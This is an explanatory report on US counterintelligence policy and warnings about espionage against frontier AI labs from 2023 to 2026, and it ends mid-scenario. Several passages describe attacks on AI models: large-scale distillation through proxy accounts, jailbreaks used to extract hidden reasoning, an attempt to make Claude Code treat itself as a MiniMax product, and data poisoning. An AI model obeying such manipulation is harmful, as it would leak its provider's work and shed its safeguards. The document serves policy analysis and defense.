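# US government counterintelligence warnings and policy on espionage against AI labs, 2023 to 2025

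## What there is to steal from an AI lab, and which agencies protect it

Between 2023 and 2025 the US government came to treat frontier AI labs as targets of foreign espionage. These are the few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials had already worried for decades about spies in weapons plants, chip factories and university laboratories. In October 2024 President Biden made protecting the labs formal policy in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. President Trump rescinded it in June 2026 but kept the aim. In its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told agencies to help companies secure their most advanced technology.

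### What a spy would want

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model if they have the hardware. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stresses that the thief benefits quickly, because they can use the model at once, adapt it by further training and avoid the cost of the research. But they get only that one model, which becomes outdated as the lab trains its successors.

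Spies can also steal a lab's know-how, or algorithmic insights. These are the techniques that make models better or cheaper, from the design of the network to methods that let a finished model answer faster. To use a stolen insight, a thief needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it, or a buyer who has them, but the same insight can then improve every later model too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of tuning a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model they went on to train more usable.

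According to the same study, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A country short of advanced chips has an extra reason to want these methods. Some insights are not worth stealing, though, because another lab finds the same thing within weeks.

Insights are also harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and monitor what leaves them, but an important idea may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in a RAND workshop said that even the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

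Training code falls somewhere between the two. A full training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many to memorize, but the method behind it is usually also described in internal documents and known to the people who wrote the code, so guarding the code alone doesn't protect the method. Chip designs matter because computing power limits what anyone can train, although whoever steals a design still needs a factory able to make the chip. Biden's memorandum asked intelligence officials to look at threats to semiconductor design and production as well as to AI itself.

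Then there are the people. Researchers know things that nobody wrote down, including which experiments failed, and they can change employers.

A 2025 opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, adds that the best target may be an unreleased model. Labs test and use these models internally before release, sometimes to speed up their own research, so a thief could get a more advanced system than any on sale. The article warns that foreign hackers might learn more about these models than US officials know. Its argument rests on incentives, and it cites no theft of an unreleased model. It does cite a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of system designs, and a 2024 charge against a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets.

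### How secrets leave

The OpenAI breach was a network intrusion, and it shows why weights are only part of the problem, since staff discuss their methods in chat messages. In NSM-25, the White House listed cyber espionage alongside three older techniques: research collaborations, investment schemes and insider threats. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks information or sabotages work. A foreign service can recruit an employee with money or blackmail, or it can send its own candidate to a job interview. Some insiders mean no harm but talk too freely at a conference.

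For RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, ten in person and ten remotely, and catalogued 44 ways to obtain an insight. The workshop participants were most concerned about human intelligence, or spying through people. They also judged that exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees gave an opening even to an amateur with a budget of $1,000. These are a small panel's ratings of what seems feasible, not a count of known thefts. Still, the concern about human intelligence makes sense, because a firewall can't stop someone from revealing a secret in conversation.

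Other routes look like ordinary business. An investor can ask for technical briefings, and a joint venture partner may need to see the code. Some governments require foreign firms to hand over technology or store data locally to do business there, which the Biden White House called "gray-zone methods". Hiring is the hardest to police. A rival may lawfully recruit a researcher for skill and experience, but it becomes a problem if the researcher brings the old employer's secrets.

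Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also requires no break-in. Developers routinely do it with their own models. It becomes a security issue when someone does it covertly and against the provider's terms, for instance by sending huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and training on the answers. The copier never sees the weights but gets a model that imitates some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The copier looks like a customer to the lab, so the lab's defense depends on spotting suspicious accounts.

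### Counterintelligence, cybersecurity and criminal law

In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) for national security law, Congress defines counterintelligence as information gathered and activities conducted to protect against espionage, sabotage and other intelligence activities by or for foreign governments. The presidential order that governs US intelligence work defines it more actively, as work to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" foreign spying. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, reproduces the order's definition in its *counterintelligence* glossary entry.

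Cybersecurity overlaps with counterintelligence, but a lab's security team focuses on keeping intruders out of its systems, whoever they are. Counterintelligence officers focus on the adversary and try to work out who is behind an attempt, what they want and what they will try next. Their work also covers approaches that involve no hacking, such as a generous consulting offer to a researcher. Prosecutors must prove a crime against a particular person, usually after the damage is done, while counterintelligence officers may prefer to watch a suspected agent quietly or warn the target before anything happens.

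People often confuse the two crimes that matter most here. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision, section 1831 of title 18, makes it a crime to steal a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Section 1832 covers ordinary trade secret theft, which carries up to 10 years. The thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. Section 1831 does not require intent or knowledge of harm to the owner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, intent to benefit a foreign government or its instrumentality is enough.

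An engineer who copies a lab's training code the week before resigning and takes it to a startup in Texas, hoping to help the startup beat the lab, commits trade secret theft. If the engineer instead takes the files to an institute abroad, knowing that a foreign ministry runs it and will benefit, the crime is economic espionage. Economic espionage is harder to prove when the recipient is a private company abroad. Such a company is not necessarily an arm of its government, so prosecutors have to prove that the two are linked and that the engineer knew of the link or intended the government to benefit.

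### Who does what

No single agency has the job of protecting AI labs. The FBI comes closest, because it leads counterintelligence inside the United States and investigates both of the crimes above. Its agents give defensive briefings, in which they tell a likely target about a threat and how to guard against it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies and helps decide what they should collect. Its National Counterintelligence and Security Center coordinates counterintelligence policy and outreach across the government, while the FBI conducts the investigations. In September 2025, Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* reported that officials were considering cuts to the center. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* instead proposed a new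 National Counterintelligence Center, and a Senate bill, as published by Bill Sponsor, would have moved the existing center to the FBI. ODNI's website still listed the center in September 2026.

The National Security Agency (NSA) helps protect the government's most sensitive networks and intercepts foreign communications, so it may learn of a planned theft before the victim does. Its AI Security Center, created in 2023, works on the security of AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security acts mainly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies on digital defense and keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are exploiting.

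Within the Commerce Department, one bureau controls exports, and another office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models by agreement with the companies. The Next Web reported that by 2026 five labs had given CAISI access to models before release, although it had no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff. The tests mostly assess what harm a model could do, not whether the lab can keep it from being stolen.

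This division of labor is confusing for the labs. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity for another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. Interviewees complained that labs had too many official contacts and received information they could not act on. The study recommended one lead agency as the labs' point of contact. It named CAISI as one candidate but said the NSA or CISA might be better suited to intelligence work.

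### What Washington can compel

The labs are private companies, so officials can warn a lab, brief it and offer to test its defenses, but they generally cannot order it to lock a server room or screen a new hire. Mitch and colleagues note that the labs' published security commitments are not legally binding, and that a general mandate would need a new law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo, reached a similar conclusion about a full licensing regime. In May 2026, a writer for Lawfare still found it unclear what authority would let a president force labs through a vetting process.

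In October 2023, Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. It required developers of powerful models to report how they protected their weights. This is the closest the government has come to imposing a general security duty on AI labs, but the requirement set no minimum standard of security, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

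Contracts give agencies more leverage, though only over companies that want government business. In NSPM-11 the White House told national security agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies mostly concern the AI that agencies buy. They require, for example, that no vendor be able to switch off a system soldiers depend on, but they have little to do with how a lab guards its research. To counter theft, the memorandum calls for partnerships with "willing private-sector companies", which could include help with vetting staff and stopping malicious distillation.

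The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review only certain foreign purchases and stakes, so it has no authority over a lab that takes no foreign investment. Biden told it to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or other proprietary insights. Criminal law punishes the thief but doesn't strengthen the lab's defenses.

Export controls have proved the most forceful of these powers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the order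 unprecedented and reported, based on Anthropic's account, that the government was worried about a way around the models' safety controls. Theft was not the stated concern. Commerce relaxed the controls about two weeks later, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government can therefore stop a lab from serving its customers almost overnight, but this power falls far short of being able to make the lab secure.

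Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary process for assessing the strongest models. In it, he disclaimed any power to require licenses, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls the framework "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses has reason to fear export controls. After the episode in June 2026, that fear is reasonable. It gives labs a reason to cooperate with officials, but it doesn't help them work out what good security requires.

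### Timeline, July 2023 to June 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | FBI officials warn that foreign states are targeting US AI companies and their staff. |
| September 2023 | The NSA announces its AI Security Center. |
| October 2023 | Security chiefs of the Five Eyes (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) hold a public summit in California on protecting innovation. |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders developers of powerful models to report how they protect their weights. |
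| April 2024 | The AI Security Center and partner agencies publish guidance on deploying AI systems securely. |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs NSM-25, which makes protecting US AI from foreign intelligence threats a national policy. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the October 2023 order. |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" export rule. |
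| June 2025 | House members introduce H.R. 3919, a bill directing the NSA to write a security playbook for advanced AI. |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which proposes a center for sharing threat information, the AI-ISAC. |
| December 2025 | The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 becomes law; section 6601 orders the NSA to write guidance against theft of AI technology. |
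| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary framework for assessing the most capable models. |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25. |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department places export controls on two Anthropic models. |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic announces that the department has relaxed those controls. |

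## Warning the industry in public: the 2023 Five Eyes summit and later advisories

The FBI began to warn publicly about foreign interest in American AI less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 26 July 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray told a cybersecurity conference in Atlanta that China had a bigger hacking program than "every other major nation combined". According to CyberScoop's *Top FBI officials warn of ‘unparalleled’ threat from China and AI*, Wray was mostly worried about what China might do with AI. Chinese hackers had already stolen huge amounts of personal and corporate data, and he expected China to train models on it and use them for more powerful hacking. Bryan Vorndran, head of the bureau's cyber division, spoke about attacks on AI systems themselves, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. He said the most sophisticated of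 these attacks still existed mostly in research papers.

Two days later, FBI officials discussed theft by foreign actors on a call with reporters. One said these actors were "increasingly targeting and collecting against" (gathering information on) US companies, universities and government laboratories. According to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*, they wanted algorithms, data expertise and computing infrastructure, and used both illegal methods and legal ones such as investment. The official also called US talent "one of the most desirable aspects in the AI supply chain" and said that foreign states were making lucrative offers to recruit it.

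RAND's 2026 study supports that emphasis on people, since its participants were also most worried about human sources. But the officials gave little evidence for their warning. In The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*, the official described several dangers but would not rank them, and said the bureau had brought no AI-related case to court. Neither outlet's account of the call names a company that spies had approached or mentions model weights.

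Thefts could already have happened without a court case, because prosecutions take time. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had started copying files in 2022, more than a year before the FBI's call.

### The Five Eyes summit

In October 2023 Wray took the warning to Silicon Valley and invited the heads of four allied security services to join him: Mike Burgess of Australia, David Vigneault of Canada, Andrew Hampton of New Zealand and Ken McCallum of Britain's MI5. They met in Palo Alto on 16 October and appeared the next day at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, chaired a panel. More than 450 people attended, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023). Hampton's agency, the NZSIS, described the purpose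 in *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023) as telling private-sector executives about states that wanted to steal their ideas.

Wray said the five chiefs met all the time but had never appeared together in public. He called the joint appearance a measure of how seriously they took the Chinese threat (Hoover Institution transcript, 2023). McCallum gave a more practical reason. MI5 had spent generations guarding government and military secrets and critical infrastructure, which meant dealing with officials and a few large companies. Now it also had to reach university researchers, startups and spin-outs, many of whom had never thought national security concerned them.

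Burgess conceded that all nations spy, but said China's behavior went well beyond that and called it the most "sustained, scaled, and sophisticated" theft of intellectual property in history. Wray said Chinese hackers break into networks while intelligence officers recruit insiders and give tasks to "non-traditional collectors", meaning people who are not professional spies. He said China also gains access through joint ventures and investments that look innocent. Burgess added that the damage is greatest when China gets both the stolen property and the expertise to use it. He wasn't talking about AI labs in particular, but the point applies to them because stolen training code is more useful to someone who can also hire the person who wrote it.

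The panel gave no figures for what China had taken, and no one on stage described a theft from an AI company.

Very little of the discussion was about the theft of AI. When Rice asked which technologies adversaries wanted, Wray listed AI along with quantum computing, biotechnology and robotics, then spent most of his answer on misuse. He said criminals and spies could use AI to find software flaws, write code to exploit them and imitate a child's voice in a fake kidnapping call. In one sentence on theft, he said that America led the field and the Chinese were "keenly interested in stealing our AI". He then returned to the data China had already stolen and how AI would help China exploit it. McCallum, who spoke next, also talked about misuse, and about how MI5 uses AI to translate and search recordings from hidden microphones.

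The summit was a warning about technology theft in general, given in a region with many AI companies. Wray's remark about startups was probably the part most relevant to the labs. He said that somewhere between "four guys in a garage" and a big business, a company's technology becomes valuable to China before the company has learned to protect it. OpenAI was a good example, though Wray didn't name it. A hacker had entered its internal messaging system earlier that year.

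### Five principles for startups

The services had brought advice as well, in the form of five principles that they called Secure Innovation. Rice asked what they were, but McCallum said that reading them out was probably not the best use of her time and sent the audience to a website. The principles tell a company to:

1. know the threats it faces;
2. secure its business environment, for instance by putting someone senior in charge of security and working out which assets matter most;
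3. secure its products, by building in protection from the start;
4. secure its partnerships, by checking investors, suppliers and collaborators;
5. secure its growth, as it hires more people and enters new markets.

This is sensible advice for a company that has never thought about spies. The fourth principle covers the investment and joint-venture routes that Wray described, and the fifth covers hiring. But the principles weren't new, since Hampton's agency said they broadly matched its existing guidance, and they weren't written for AI. They didn't cover how many people at a lab should have access to a file of model weights, or how to notice someone copying it.

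Britain launched longer guidance for startups and investors on the day of the panel. In October 2024 the five services issued shared security advice for emerging technology companies, based on the British material. As evidence that such campaigns work, McCallum cited Trusted Research, an older campaign aimed at universities. He said a survey found that 84% of the universities that had received its guidance had changed how they made decisions. That is a good result for a guidance campaign, but the survey relied on universities' own reports and can't show whether less was stolen from them.

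### Openness and the suspicion of Asian Americans

Rice asked the chiefs whether security would damage the openness that makes American research strong, and how they could respond to China without coming to resemble it. Hampton answered that security and innovation were "entirely compatible", because a product is worth more if its makers built security in early. McCallum was more careful, saying it would be a false victory to make the average startup "as hard an intelligence target as MI5 should be", and that his agency wrote its guidance with the people who had to follow it. He said universities should stay open by default and watch for the most egregious risks, such as a doctoral student in advanced robotics whose sponsor is the Chinese army. Vigneault said Canada's new rules for research grants took a similar approach, warning scientists against partnerships with seven Chinese universities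 that have military ties.

Those examples are easy because almost everyone would agree about them. Hampton's answer is too simple for a research lab, where showing an experiment to fewer people also means that fewer people can improve it. But the frontier labs were less open than Stanford to begin with. By the summer of 2023, Anne Neuberger, a White House official, was already describing leading AI firms as moving away from open-source models. They were doing so for commercial reasons, so advice to guard their secrets suited their business.

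Rice raised the other objection, that some early efforts had seemed to treat people of Chinese descent as suspect because of their ethnic background, and she invited Wray to respond. He said the threat was the Chinese government and the Communist Party, and that Chinese Americans were often their victims. He described a student at an American university who had praised the Tiananmen Square protesters. Within a day, Chinese security officers had visited the student's family in China, and the parents called the student in a panic. Burgess and Vigneault also said they had no quarrel with Chinese people.

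Rice didn't name the early efforts, but the best known was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in 2018 to prioritize cases of trade secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions rather than for spying, and several cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. A month later Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, ended the initiative. Olsen defended the prosecutors' motives but said grouping the cases under that name had fed a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department kept investigating Chinese espionage under a broader strategy that also covered Russia,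 Iran and North Korea.

The problem continued after the program ended, and one of the chiefs, Vigneault, gave an example of it on stage when he said China had passed legislation to force "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to help its intelligence services. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 puts that duty on Chinese organizations and citizens, not on Canadians or Americans of Chinese descent. Beijing may well pressure such people anyway, as it did the student in Wray's story, but an employer who took Vigneault's statement literally would have to suspect a large part of the AI workforce.

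That would be unfair and bad for an AI lab's security. Researchers with parents in China are among the most likely to be threatened, so they are also among the most useful people to hear from when it happens. But someone who expects to lose their job over a phone call from home has a strong reason not to report it. A lab can apply the lesson of Wray's story by telling staff how this kind of pressure works and promising to help anyone who comes forward.

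China's embassy in Washington called the accusations made at the summit groundless and said that China protected intellectual property. The chiefs had not described any particular theft from an AI company, so the embassy had no specific allegation to answer.

### What a company can do with a warning

A security team can act on a warning if it learns who the attackers are, what they want and how to recognize them. Recognizing them matters most in daily work, when defenders search their systems for indicators, which are traces such as a suspicious network address or a cluster of accounts with the same payment details. In 2023 the officials named China and described its usual methods, but they did not name an AI lab or an incident, and they gave no indicators.

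Officials had reasons to keep their public warnings vague, since spies read them too and may learn from a precise one how they were caught. Wray said the FBI privately gives universities specific technical indicators when it learns that someone has targeted them. He also said each of the bureau's 56 field offices has someone assigned to work with companies.

The most persuasive case for detail came from a story about a Canadian business leader. Intelligence officers showed this person that guidance components had turned up in Russian drones in Ukraine, which the business leader had not known. The speaker's point was that it is "not enough to cry wolf" and that concrete examples win people over. (The transcript credits the story to Wray, but the speaker was evidently Vigneault.)

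By 2026 AI companies were supplying examples themselves. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security. DeepSeek had used Claude partly to score answers while training its own model by reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that commercial proxy services were running the accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic to hide them. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours. The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still attempting distillation.

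On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill US frontier models. He wrote that these entities were mainly based in China and used large numbers of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), he conceded that the resulting models don't match the originals, but said they appear to on certain benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

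Kratsios committed the government to telling US companies about the tactics and actors involved, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026).

Kratsios's memorandum was more precise than the 2023 warnings because it described one technique in one industry. But the labs already knew more than it contained, and it named no Chinese company. The next day, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Kratsios may have left out the names because President Trump was due to visit Beijing the following month. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the plan "a little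 governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry China's labs. In June, Trump also issued NSPM-11, which ordered the protection of US models from distillation.

### The September 2026 advisory

In summer 2026 Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory, the government's most detailed public warning about the copying of American AI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The advisory listed the US models the companies had targeted and, often, what the companies wanted from them. MiniMax, for example, took software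 engineering and reasoning data for its M2 model. It also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The agencies also explained how the companies got access to the models. They bought it through "transfer stations", a gray market of proxies that get around the US providers' regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace, and they shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* explains that some asked a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because providers hide much of the real reasoning and a company copying the model can learn more from the steps than from the answer alone. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call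 Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it.

Much of this rests on the agencies' word, and some of the details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when only some of the older GPT-4 models on the list existed. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating V3, but then the period they give is wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive license, so training on its outputs takes nothing OpenAI was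 trying to keep.

These look like compilation errors. They make the lists less reliable about individual models, but they don't cast much doubt on the main finding, because Anthropic and OpenAI had reported distillation campaigns months earlier, based on their own records.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of a large model's training data; DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion. But distilled data matters mostly late in training, when a fairly small set of good examples can teach a model to reason. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to improve several smaller models. Distillation could therefore have mattered a great deal, but the agencies' figures don't show how good the Chinese models would have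 been without it.

They make a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The agencies were cautious about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which suggests that officials knew about them but not that they ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The distinction matters for counterintelligence, and on the public evidence, this is a case of companies copying competitors with their government probably aware of it.

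### What the agencies advised

The advisory gives security teams the indicators that the 2023 warnings lacked: new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person could generate, and groups of accounts with similar registration or payment details. A lab can check for each of these automatically.

A more contentious recommendation is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. A provider might shorten the reasoning or vary the style so that the answers make worse training data. The agencies say that providers should inform legitimate safety researchers of such changes, but a lab can't always tell legitimate users from distillers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding distillation in ordinary traffic to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration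 vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). A company that sends a model millions of legal documents may look like a distiller, and if the lab guesses wrong, that customer gets worse answers without being told why. The changes may not fool distillers for long either, since the agencies report that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect them.

The agencies also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, because a campaign spread over several of them may look harmless to each. They don't say who should organize this. According to Just Security, uncertainty about what antitrust law allows competitors to share had already limited exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry in 2014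 by saying that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing about cyber threats. The government could issue a similar statement about distillation with little effort.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, calling the accusations groundless and accusing the United States of seeking an AI monopoly, the Associated Press (2026) reported. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also said, correctly, that distillation was a common practice, including among American firms. The agencies had themselves called the technique legitimate. They objected to disguised access and broken terms of use, which the ministry's argument doesn't address. The charge of double standards is harder for the labs to rebut. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that authors,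 artists and media companies are suing US AI companies for training on their work without permission.

### Why distillation is a different problem from stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities they haven't thought to test, and never needs to contact the lab again. A distiller gets only what appears in the model's answers, so they have to keep querying the model and start again when the lab releases something better.

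A stolen model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests unless the thief removes it with further training, but a distilled copy may never learn to refuse them. If the copier collects only answers about programming and mathematics, the new model learns those skills from data that contains no refusals. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives as a main reason for concern that powerful abilities can spread this way without their original safeguards.

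A lab can't lock away its model's answers as it can the weights, because it sells the answers, but it can make large-scale copying slower and more expensive. An unreleased model is mostly safe from distillation because outsiders can't question it, though a thief could still take its weights. The advice of September 2026 therefore does little for a lab worried about its unreleased models, or about the recruited employees the FBI had in mind in July 2023.

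The government also depends on the labs for information. The NSA may be the first to learn that a foreign service plans to break into a lab, but the best evidence of distillation is usually in the companies' own logs, and each company sees only its share.

Prosecutors would have trouble with distillation too. The law on economic espionage covers obtaining a trade secret by deception, and opening thousands of accounts under false names is certainly deceptive, but it is hard to call an answer secret when the lab would sell the same one to almost anybody. The case would be stronger if someone used a jailbreak to extract hidden reasoning, but the people responsible are mostly in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

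That is why Congress has looked at sanctions instead. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would have the government identify foreign companies that extract US models, publish their names and consider restricting their access to American technology. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to. A Just Security article describes that discretion as a strength, because the president could withhold a penalty in exchange for better behavior. Sanctions would also affect companies outside China. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more closely, and some American companies build on the models in question. Anysphere, the San Francisco startup behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had based its latest product on an open model from Moonshot.

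## Working with AI companies in private: FBI outreach and briefings

In private, an FBI agent can be more specific than a public advisory and tell a company which investor, job applicant or network address to worry about.

The bureau's Counterintelligence Division used to run a partnership program with a branch in every field office, according to an archived FBI page. An FBI unit chief told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies said they wanted "one place to call" instead, so the bureau created the Office of Private Sector. The unit chief said a company could call if, for example, an employee might be trying to sell information to a foreign adversary.

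InfraGard's *Enhancing Engagement Efforts to Stay Ahead of the Threat* explains that the office keeps track of the bureau's dealings with business, while the field offices meet the companies. The office doesn't conduct investigations. Each of the 56 field offices has a private sector coordinator, who gets to know local executives and connects them with the right agents. The San Francisco field office covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

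The FBI has since reorganized. In 2022 it listed the Office of Private Sector as part of its Intelligence Branch, but a newer Department of Justice chart shows no such branch and has an "Office of Engagement" instead. The Security Industry Association's *How Industry Partnerships Advance Security, Innovation and Growth* (2026) still listed a speaker from the Office of Private Sector in May 2026.

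The FBI also runs two membership groups. The Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC) had more than 600 member companies in 2022. An applicant needs a recommendation from the local coordinator and then a vote by a membership committee. DSAC scheduled four of these votes in 2026. InfraGard has tens of thousands of individual members, with one council on AI and another on insider threats. According to the InfraGard National Members Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its webinars with the Office of Private Sector reached more than 5,000 members in fiscal year 2025.

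Only one of the eleven sessions in that series had AI in its title. Others covered human trafficking, cryptocurrency fraud and the water supply. A session on North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false names, was probably more useful to a lab. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

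The FBI tries to introduce startup founders to an agent before anything goes wrong. In a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024), Jonathan Lenzner, then the FBI's chief of staff, described a "founders initiative" in which venture capital firms help the bureau identify promising founders.

### Briefings, notifications and requests for evidence

A defensive briefing comes before any known theft. Agents might explain how foreign intelligence services approach researchers in general, or warn that a particular investor works for such a service. Much of what they know is classified and most lab employees have no clearance, so the lab may hear the conclusion without the evidence. Lenzner said the bureau tries to be responsive "even when we can't be transparent". A lab may then have to decide whether to turn away an investor or restrict an employee's access based on a claim it can't check.

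The person at risk may not want to hear the warning either. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that US intelligence officials became alarmed about a relationship between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a businesswoman they suspected of spying for China. China has denied any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think the company lost any secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive in such a position may be "emotionally invested and unwilling to listen" by the time a security professional speaks up.

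In a victim notification, the FBI tells a company that someone has already broken into its systems. Agents may have found the company's files on a hacker's server, or traces of the same intruder at another company. They can share technical indicators from what they found. At Stanford in 2023, FBI Director Christopher Wray said that the more sophisticated companies were also conducting joint operations with the bureau to disrupt adversaries, according to the Hoover Institution transcript.

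The FBI also seeks information from companies, and Lenzner said the bureau wanted "a reasonable way" to obtain it through lawful process. A lab can generally hand over its own server logs and door records voluntarily, but privacy law may protect its customers' conversations, and agents may need a warrant or another court order to get them. This distinction matters in distillation cases, where much of the evidence consists of questions that customers typed into a model.

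### From a first tip to a changed control or a case

Suppose an unknown consulting firm offers a lab researcher $1,000 for a short paper on the future of AI. The researcher writes it and gets paid, and then the client asks how the lab trains its models.

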